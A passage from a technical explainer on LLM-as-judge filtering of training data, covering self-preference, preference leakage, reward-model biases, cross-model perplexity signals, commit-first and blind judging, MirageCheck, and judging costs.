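The team's other explanation for why Qwen3 and DeepSeek gain so little from judging themselves is that they already check their answers while solving. The team searched the solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

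If this is right, the false acceptance rate, F, can become high without any change in the judge. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 problems wrong at the first attempt and can find 30 of those mistakes when it checks. If it checks only at the judging stage, it rejects those 30 and accepts the other 10, so F is 10/40, or 25%. If it also checks as it works, it corrects the 30 before it finishes. Only the other 10 reach the judging stage, and it accepts them all, so F is 100%.

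| | Accuracy before filtering | F | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checking while solving | 60% | 25% | 85.7% |
| Checking while solving | 90% | 100% | 90% |

The second model is the better choice, even though its self-filter has no effect. A judge from another model family could still help, because it might detect some of the remaining 10 mistakes.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from comparing four model families that also differ in age, training and accuracy. A phrase such as "wait" does not prove that a check happened or that it worked. A better test would have one model solve the same problems with its reasoning switched on and off, then judge both sets of solutions. The explanation is also compatible with a bias towards similar solutions, since a model can correct the mistakes it detects and score the rest too leniently.

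### Strong writers and weak judges

Strong models also accept more of their own errors because those errors are hard for any judge to spot. Nearly all the judges in *Variation in Verification* caught a smaller share of mistakes when the writer was stronger. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. The two Qwen models share a developer, which may have made the drop larger, but the trend also appeared when the judge and writer were unrelated. The comparison used only problems that every writer had got wrong at least once, so the strong writers' errors were not simply on harder problems.

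The team found that weak writers make more surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. A strong writer that misses a case early tends to carry the mistake through consistently, so the result reads like a correct solution.

This makes a large difference when the judge is used to filter answers. Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time and its judge accepts 95% of the good answers. Filtering raises accuracy to 92.2% if the judge rejects 68% of the wrong answers, but only to 82.1% if it rejects 17%.

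More capable models are more accurate judges on average, but how much ability helps depends on the problem's difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, judging accuracy rose steadily with the judge's own ability to solve them. On hard maths problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, compared with 50% for random verdicts.

A developer may want to use a weaker judge to save money, but in the team's comparison the weak judge matched the strong one mainly where judging achieved little. GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B added similar amounts on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong writers, but in these cases each added at most about 10 points, and often less.

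It can make more sense to spend money on the judge than on the writer. On 181 fairly easy maths problems, Gemma 2 9B was 10.3 points less accurate than Gemma 2 27B. The smaller model's mistakes were easier to remove, so the difference fell to 2.5 points after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers.

### When the judge trained the writer

A different judge model can still share the generator's preferences, because developers often train one model on another's output. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge favours a "student" model trained on text from the judge or a related model, and calls this favouritism preference leakage.

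GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Researchers then fine-tuned separate copies of two pretrained models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The same three models that wrote the answers judged the fine-tuned models against each other on two sets of open-ended questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

The preference leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average win rate that student gets from both judges. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The score is the mean of this percentage and the same calculation for Gemini and its student.

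With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen students, the scores were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%, in the same order. A score near zero may mean that neither judge favoured its own student, or that both judges had the same preferences. In the second case, a developer who replaced GPT-4o with Llama would get a judge with much the same preferences, even though it came from another company.

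Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students.

| Relationship | Who wrote the student's training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | the judge | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts | a student of the judge | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, new prompts | a student of the judge | 22.3% |
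| Same family, same series | a close relative of the judge | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | a more distant relative of the judge | 2.8% |

One Mistral model was trained on the judge's text, and a second was trained on the first model's text. The judge favoured the second almost as much as the first. This inheritance is the most awkward result for developers, because a developer who trains a generator on an open data collection may not know that the proposed judge, or a model trained on its text, wrote part of it. Leakage also rose with the share of such data in the training mix, and it did not clearly disappear below any particular share.

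The low score for different series may partly reflect the judges used, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which are older and weaker models. A judge that often votes at random gets a low leakage score whatever its preferences. The main experiment also had no gold labels, so its scores measure how much judges disagree in favour of their students, but not how many flawed answers they accept.

The judges did not seem to recognise their students. When asked to pick out a student's text, they were right 30% to 53% of the time, roughly at or below chance. A small trained classifier could tell which of the three students had written a text 82.4% of the time. The students had evidently picked up consistent patterns, which the judges could respond to without identifying the source. This fits the familiarity explanation of self-preference better than the recognition explanation. In a later test, another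 model rewrote the answers to remove their style. This reduced the score from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

Correcting the verdicts afterwards worked better than telling the judge to be fair. Li and colleagues collected human verdicts on pairs of answers in which one came from a student of GPT-4. They measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose the student than wrongly chose the other model. This gap was 17.8 points at first and 18.3 with a warning in the prompt. It fell to 7.3 when they used a separate set of examples to estimate the bias and adjust for it.

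### What a second judge costs

Suppose a developer needs 100,000 verdicts, each with 1,500 tokens of input (the question, the revision and the instructions) and 300 tokens of output. The total is 150 million input tokens and 30 million output tokens. A judge priced at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens would cost $600 + $600 = $1,200. One priced at $2 and $10 would cost $600.

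These sums are small next to the cost of training a large model, but they grow quickly if the judge reasons at length. An extra 2,000 output tokens per verdict would raise the first bill to $5,200. Leaving out the reasoning may not be worth the saving, since the judge in Zhou's maths loop caught far more errors when it had to solve the problem first. Repeating the filter over five training rounds multiplies the cost by five. Having the generator judge its own text also uses computing time, so the extra cost of using a different model is the difference between the cost of its verdicts and the cost of the generator's.

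If each verdict takes ten seconds, 100,000 verdicts would take more than 11 days one after another, or just under three hours with 100 running at once. This delay hardly matters for a filter that runs once, but it recurs every round in a loop that trains on each batch of verdicts before producing the next.

A developer who rents a judge depends on another company's usage limits and its decisions about which models to keep. Li and colleagues had to use Gemini 2.0 for their rewriting test because Gemini 1.5 was no longer available, and they had to remeasure their baseline for GPT and Llama students and their counterparts. Likewise, if a developer changes judges between training rounds, a new pass rate may reflect the new judge and not the generator. An open-weight judge avoids this dependence, but the developer needs the hardware to run it.

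**Terms of use.** Providers of commercial models commonly restrict the use of their models' output to build competing models. A judge's verdicts are output, and using them to filter training data affects what another model learns. Whether the restriction covers a bare "accept" depends on the contract. It more clearly covers a judge's written critique or corrected answer that goes into the training data. Licences for open-weight models can also carry conditions, so a developer needs to check the current terms before collecting verdicts.

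**Data leaving the organisation.** To use a hosted judge, the developer has to send it the full question as well as the revision. The traveller's question contains only flight times, but other users' questions may contain medical details, unpublished code or a client's documents. The developer can remove names, but this may also remove facts the judge needs.

A weaker judge may reject good revisions because it cannot follow them. The earlier filter accepted 63 of 70 good revisions and 9 of 30 flawed ones. If a new judge accepts 60% of good revisions (T) and 15% of flawed ones (F), it accepts 42 good revisions and 4.5 flawed ones from the same set. Accuracy among accepted revisions rises from 87.5% to 90.3%, but the developer now needs 150 revisions instead of 100 to get 63 good ones.

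*Variation in Verification* found that judges reject more correct answers as problems get harder. Judges often solve the problem themselves and compare their solution with the answer they are judging, so they reject a correct answer when their own is wrong. On the hard problems, 39.1% of wrongful rejections contained a mistake of this kind. Filtering revisions with such a judge therefore shifts the training data towards easy problems, and the judge's accuracy figure does not reveal this.

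### Training towards the second judge's tastes

A generator trained on another model's verdicts learns that model's preferences. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured such preferences in five reward models, networks trained to score answers as people would. Four of the five were at or near the top of a public ranking.

All five reward models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with an admission of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at preferring them to wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. A generator trained on these scores would learn to sound certain whether it was right or not.

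The direction of a bias can also change with the judge. The oldest of the five judges favoured long answers to maths problems. Some newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, overcorrected and chose short wrong answers over long correct ones. Switching judges could therefore replace overly long answers with overly short ones.

Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward scores depend on which model a text sounds like. For each of ten language models, they calculated how predictable 4,800 answers were to that model compared with a panel of others. The correlations with the reward scores averaged about 0.1, but some reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. Squaring these figures suggests that resemblance to a particular model is associated with about 1% of the variation in the rankings on average, and 4% to 16% in the strongest cases. Even a small preference can matter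 in training, because it is present in every comparison used to train the generator.

Using a second model only for verdicts is safer than also having it rewrite the answers, because the generator absorbs less from it. When Li and colleagues trained a student only on a judge's choices between answers that other models had written, the leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% when they trained it on the judge's own text. The 5.2% figure comes from a single round of training, though, and Zhou's repeated rounds produced errors that even judges not used in the training missed.

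### Judging fewer revisions

The easiest way to save money is to show the second judge only the revisions that the generator has approved, since the filter will discard the rest anyway. This doesn't change the final training set, and if the generator approves 72% of revisions, the bill falls from $1,200 to $864. However, good revisions that the generator wrongly rejected stay excluded, so this design suits a generator that tends to approve too many of its own revisions.

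A developer can also have the second model judge a random sample. Judging 2,000 revisions out of 100,000 costs $24 at the higher price. If the judge rejects 20% of them, the rejection rate for the full set is probably within about two percentage points of that. This is precise enough to compare two batches or to decide whether a full check is worth the cost, but the flawed revisions outside the sample still go into the training data. The second judge's mistakes also affect the estimate, and people could label a few hundred of the same revisions to measure them.

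A third design sends the second judge only the doubtful cases, such as when the generator's score is close to the pass mark or two cheap judges disagree. It saves the most money when the cheap judges are usually right and their mistakes tend to be among the doubtful cases. But it doesn't catch confident mistakes. If the generator adds 40 and 25 to get 55 and gives the bus answer a 9, the answer never reaches the second judge.

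### A second model's surprise

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) describes a way to look for confident mistakes that takes little compute. A second model reads the question and the answer but generates no text. The researchers calculate its perplexity on the answer, which is high when the model gives the answer a low probability. In their example, Llama-3-8B confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered the Second World War, and Qwen2.5-7B gives "1942" a low probability.

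They also tried the second model's entropy, which measures how uncertain it is about each next token, regardless of which token actually follows. They tested both signals on seven small models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. The table compares these signals with two other ways of using the second model, for pairs in which the second model was at least 5 points more accurate than the writer. The figures are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

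| Use of the second model | MMLU (multiple choice) | TriviaQA with a source text | TriviaQA without one | GSM8K (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the answer | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Entropy while reading it | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if it is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Answering the question itself and comparing | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

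On multiple-choice questions, the second model's perplexity on the writer's answers separated right from wrong nearly as well as having the second model produce its own answer, and far better than asking it for an instant yes or no. Perplexity was especially useful where the writer's own uncertainty didn't indicate whether its answer was right. On MMLU, OLMo-7B's entropy separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance (0.503), while Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity on the same answers scored 0.896.

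On maths, solving the problem again was much better. One reason may be that perplexity averages over every token, so a single surprising token has little effect in a long answer. Suppose a judge gives every token in a 100-token solution a probability of 0.9, for a perplexity of 1.11. If one wrong number has a probability of only 0.01, the perplexity rises to just 1.16. Scoring only the final number did not help in Gorbett and Jana's test, perhaps because that number is no longer surprising once the model has read the faulty working. For example, a reader would expect an arrival time of 15:45 after "40 plus 25 is 55".

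The signal also disappears when both models lack the same knowledge. On TriviaQA, Mistral-7B as the writer and Qwen2.5-7B as the second model were almost equally accurate, and perplexity scored 0.42, worse than guessing. A more capable second model did help on that dataset. On MMLU, the size of the accuracy gap made no clear difference, and some of the best results came from models of the same size but different families. On some tasks, then, a second model that was trained differently can help even if it is no more capable. Gorbett and Jana did not test a second model weaker than the writer, so their results do not cover a developer whose generator is already the best model available.

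In the price example, omitting written verdicts would remove the 300 output tokens and halve the bill. But the method requires the probabilities that the second model assigns to text it did not write, and commercial services do not always provide them, as Wataoka and colleagues found with GPT-4. This makes an open-weight model that the developer runs the more practical choice.

Low perplexity is a poor criterion for accepting training data because it favors text the second model would have been likely to write. A correct answer in unusual words may fail, and a familiar mistake may pass. Filtering on perplexity would therefore apply the familiarity bias directly, based on what is familiar to the second model instead of the generator. Gorbett and Jana propose the signal partly for choosing which answers should get a more expensive check. If it flags 20,000 of the 100,000 revisions, full verdicts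 on those cost $240 at the higher price, plus the cost of the first reading. The developer should also have a small random sample of the unflagged revisions checked, because they will include mistakes that both models consider likely text.

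## Changing how the same model judges

A developer who cannot use a second model can still change what the first one does before it gives a verdict. The methods below do this, unlike fresh conversations and synonym swaps, which change what the judge reads.

### Answering the question first

In the self-play experiment, Zhou instructed Qwen3-4B to solve each maths problem independently when grading. But the prompt also limited the reply to two scores and an explanation, so the model had nowhere to work out a solution before scoring. Zhou then tried three stricter versions of the prompt with the same model.

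| Version | What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | reads the answer and scores it from 0 to 1 | 89% |
| Recompute | does the same, with an added instruction to solve the problem first and reject if uncertain | 71.9% |
| Commit first | reads the answer, writes "My answer:" and its own result, and accepts only if the two match | 1.2% |
| Blind | solves the problem without seeing the answer, and accepts only if the two match | 1.0% |

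The first three figures come from 128 test questions and the last from all 1,319. All four cover answers the model wrote after training had made its errors more convincing.

A judge given the recompute prompt can still accept the bus answer's mistaken "40 plus 25 is 55" and continue from that total. The commit-first prompt requires the judge to write down its own figure for the spare time first. If the judge writes 5 minutes and the answer gives 15, the rule rejects the answer, however well written it is.

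The blind judge still accepted 97% of the right answers. By the filter formula, about 96% of the answers it accepted before training would be right, compared with about 28% for the scoring judge. Committing first also worked for Llama-3.1-8B, which then accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

Zhou concludes that the scoring judge fails because seeing an answer pulls its judgment towards that answer, an effect known as anchoring. The extra reasoning may matter just as much. On the same 128 questions, Qwen3-4B was right only about 30% of the time when it had to answer without reasoning, but the answers it committed to as a judge were right 97% of the time, so it must have worked through the problems before committing. In a later test on answers by Gemma-3-12B, with reasoning switched off, Zhou gave the scoring judge 256 tokens and the blind judge 2,048. The scoring judge accepted over 60% of the wrong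 answers and the blind judge accepted 1% or less, but the two differed in both procedure and token limit. Giving the recompute prompt 2,048 tokens too would show how much the commitment adds.

Zhou also used the blind verdict as the training reward. Over three runs, the blind judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, so false acceptances could not widen the judge–truth gap. The model's accuracy stayed about the same, but even training on the known solutions had barely raised it.

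### The limit set by the judge's own errors

A judge that accepts only matching answers can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. It therefore cannot accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong. If s is the share of them that it solves correctly, its false acceptance rate F obeys

F ≤ 1 − s

Zhou reports a solve accuracy of 0.93 for Qwen3-4B, so F can be at most 7%. The measured F is lower, at 1.2%, because the judge's wrong answers can differ from the generator's. At these rates, about one in six of the judge's wrong answers matched the generator's.

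The limit assumes that the judge reached its answer independently, so Zhou uses it to detect judges that did not. The recompute judge's 71.9% is far above 7%, so it cannot have been solving the problems on its own and comparing results. Zhou calculates that at least 1.2 bits of information passed from the answer the judge was shown into its own solution. That calculation assumes the judge produced a solution as instructed. If it skipped that step, the high rate shows only that it did not do the check.

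The value s measures accuracy only on the problems the generator got wrong, which can be far below the model's overall accuracy. Suppose a model reasons carefully and solves 93 of 100 problems. Acting as a blind judge with the same amount of reasoning, it solves the same 93, plus one of the seven it missed. Its overall accuracy is 94%, but s is 1/7, or 14%, and the limit on F is 86%. If it repeats its original mistake on five of the seven, it accepts those five wrong answers.

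Zhou's judge had a high s because the generator had to answer without its normal reasoning, so it missed many problems it could otherwise have solved. A developer in that position could skip the filter and train on the judge's worked solutions. When the generator has already reasoned as well as it can, the judge is more likely to repeat the mistakes that remain.

Matching also limits the true acceptance rate, because the judge rejects a right answer whenever its own is wrong.

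### When the judge cannot solve the problem either

The method did not help a weak judge on code. In Zhou's test, Qwen3-1.7B picked from 16 programs it had written for each problem. The judge–truth gap for its picks widened from 58.8 to 63.7 points when it had to outline its own algorithm before scoring each program, and to 66.4 when it had to write a complete runnable program instead. Zhou attributes this to the model's own solutions being mostly wrong, which gave it a bad standard to compare against.

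The rise may not mean that committing first does harm. On the problems where Qwen3-1.7B's solution did not hit the length limit, the gap was 56.2 points, though this is a different set of problems. The test does show that committing first did not help a judge that could not solve the task.

The gap did fall for Qwen3-8B, from 37.8 points to 22.7, and it ended at 22.5 for Qwen3-14B. But neither model had written the programs, so in this test the method helped only when a larger model did the judging. The limit on F does not apply here either, because two correct programs can look completely different and the judge has to decide for itself whether they are equivalent.

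Re-solving did even worse on medical images. When Jin and colleagues' models answered again without seeing their first, wrong answers, they repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. (The 75.7% given earlier excludes new answers that a later check marked as correct.) Only 8.3% of the new answers were right, so the limit on F was about 92%, which gives almost no protection.

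When the team based the verdict only on whether a model's re-solved answer matched its original one, the models accepted about 90% of their wrong answers, compared with 73% when they judged the answers directly. That also exceeds the 79% repetition rate, so the comparison step may have passed some answers that did not match.

In both the maths and image results, hiding the answer removes its influence on the judge, but this helps only if the judge can then get right what the generator got wrong. Qwen3-4B could do the arithmetic once it had room to work through it, but the image models mostly read the scans no better the second time.

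Many revisions also have no answer to match. Two good replies to a request for advice may have almost no sentences in common, so a judge that required a match would reject nearly everything. If it accepted replies that resembled its own, it would be rewarding familiar text. Zhou suggests having the judge commit to a rubric or executable tests instead, but has not tried either as a replacement for exact matching. For now, the method suits only the checkable parts of a revision, such as the 15 minutes in the bus answer, and not whether the advice is clear or the tone is right.

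### Testing one difference between two answers

Jin and colleagues' remedy, MirageCheck, has the model check one specific difference between its answer and a rival answer. The model's answer might be, for example, that a scan shows fluid in the left lung. MirageCheck applies only to answers the judge has already accepted, and every step uses the same model in a fresh conversation.

1. **Contrast.** The model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, and this time says the right lung. Working without the image, it turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as which lung contains fluid.
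2. **Measure.** The model looks at the image and answers only that question. It sees neither of the two earlier answers.
3. **Bind.** The model reads this observation alongside the two answers, in random order and without labels, and picks the one that the observation supports. The original answer stays accepted only if the model picks it.

The rival answer is used to show what needs checking, not as a vote against the original. To test why this matters, Jin and colleagues gave five models a true fact about the position of a marked region in an image. A fact that settled the question raised the share of correct verdicts from 48% to 57%, while an equally true but irrelevant fact lowered it to 44%. Even with the deciding fact, the models often reached the wrong verdict or none at all.

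MirageCheck had a false acceptance rate of 44.8%, which was 14.6 points lower than the 59.4% of the best competing method, where the model described the image before it saw the answer. Another table in the paper, covering the same models and datasets, implies a gap of 19.4 points, and Jin and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Compared with ordinary self-judging, MirageCheck reduced false acceptance by about 26 points, going by the more cautious set of figures.

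MirageCheck also rejects more correct answers. The team reports this most fully for PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets.

| Method on PMC-VQA | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-judging | 72.5% | 85.2% |
| Withdrawing some acceptances at random | 66.3% | 76.9% |
| Withdrawing acceptance if re-solving disagrees | 64.9% | 81.3% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 68.6% |

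MirageCheck raised the share of correct answers rejected from 14.8% to 31.4%, discarding about a fifth of the correct answers that the ordinary judge had accepted. It also discarded 44% of the wrong answers that judge had accepted, so it was not just rejecting at random. The random control is supposed to withdraw as many acceptances as MirageCheck, but its figures imply that it withdrew only about 9%. A properly matched control would probably have performed worse, since random withdrawal removes correct and wrong answers alike.

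Averages across all five datasets imply that the true acceptance rate fell from about 81% to 64%. With 41% of answers initially correct, the filter formula gives an accuracy of about 50% among accepted answers, up from 45% with ordinary self-judging. About half of the resulting training set would still be wrong.

It is also unclear where all of the gain comes from. MirageCheck needs a rival answer that disagrees with the original, but re-solving produced a clearly different answer to only about a quarter of the questions the models had got wrong. An earlier trial that acted only on disagreements caught 23.9% of false acceptances, about as many as that share would allow, while the full method caught about 37%. The full method averaged about nine model calls per answer on the two datasets where the team recorded them all. That is more than the three steps seem to require, so the outline may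 leave something out. In a separate test, a majority vote over nine ordinary verdicts still accepted 76% of wrong answers, compared with 56% for MirageCheck, so extra calls alone did not produce the gain.

Jin and colleagues also put MirageCheck into their five-turn revision loop. Average accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it started, whereas it fell to 38.6% with ordinary self-judging. But one model, MedGemma, accepted wrong answers more often with MirageCheck on three of the five datasets.

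The same idea could work on text. For the bus answer, a rival answer of 5 minutes would lead to the question "What is 40 plus 25?", which the model might answer correctly when it can't see its faulty working. But Jin and colleagues tested only medical images, and the check cannot begin if the model makes the same mistake every time. At nine calls per answer, it may also cost more than one verdict from a different model.

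### Reasoning for longer before the verdict

A simpler change is to let the judge reason before it decides. Chen, Wei and colleagues tested this on cases where a judge's own answer was wrong and another model's was right. In their main experiments, the judge had to give its verdict as a single token, without reasoning first. They then let the same models reason step by step, and tested versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The table shows how often judges preferred their own wrong answer, averaged over five pairs of models.

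| Test | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| MBPP+ (programs) | 52% | 32% | 11% |

Reasoning helped in all three tests, but least with knowledge questions. This fits the results for re-solving, since a judge can find an arithmetic slip or a bug by working through the answer, but reasoning cannot supply a fact it never learned. On maths, short reasoning produced a large part of the improvement with about 100 to 240 tokens, compared with about 800 to 1,500 for long reasoning.

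Comparing no reasoning with short reasoning shows the effect of reasoning more clearly, because the model and the answers stay the same. The long-reasoning judges are different models, and they apparently judged their own answers, so they faced a different set of mistakes. Some of the drop from 52% to 11% on programs may come from the change of model.

The rate would also fall if reasoning merely made a judge less consistent, because the measure counts conflicting verdicts as ties rather than as votes for the wrong answer.

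Roytburg and colleagues repeated the short-reasoning test with their control for other models' mistakes and found only limited evidence that reasoning reduces self-preference. Self-preference fell in some cases but rose for Qwen models and in the MMLU results overall. They did not report a test of the long-reasoning models, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the right-hand column of the table.

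The two findings can both be right. Suppose that without reasoning, a judge votes for its own wrong answers 50% of the time and for other models' wrong answers 45% of the time. With reasoning, these rates fall to 30% and 20%. Chen, Wei and colleagues' measure improves by 20 points because the judge catches more of its own mistakes. Under Roytburg and colleagues' control, self-preference rises from 5 points to 10 because the judge improves even more on other models' mistakes.

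Part of the disagreement may also come from Roytburg and colleagues' use of averaged probabilities instead of final verdicts. A judge that has just written reasoning that favors one answer will usually give that answer a probability close to 1. Reasoning can therefore turn a 55% preference into nearly a full vote, which could make a small bias look larger.

On a leaderboard, the gap that Roytburg and colleagues measure matters more, because it can distort the ranking. For a training filter, the fall from 50% to 30% would be useful even if that gap grew.

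Longer reasoning is still a weaker safeguard than committing to an answer first. In Chen, Wei and colleagues' study, the judges read both answers before reasoning, so they could use the extra tokens to defend the one they already agreed with. Both studies also had judges choose between two answers, one of them correct. A judge scoring a single revision has no correct answer to compare it with, so reasoning may help it less.
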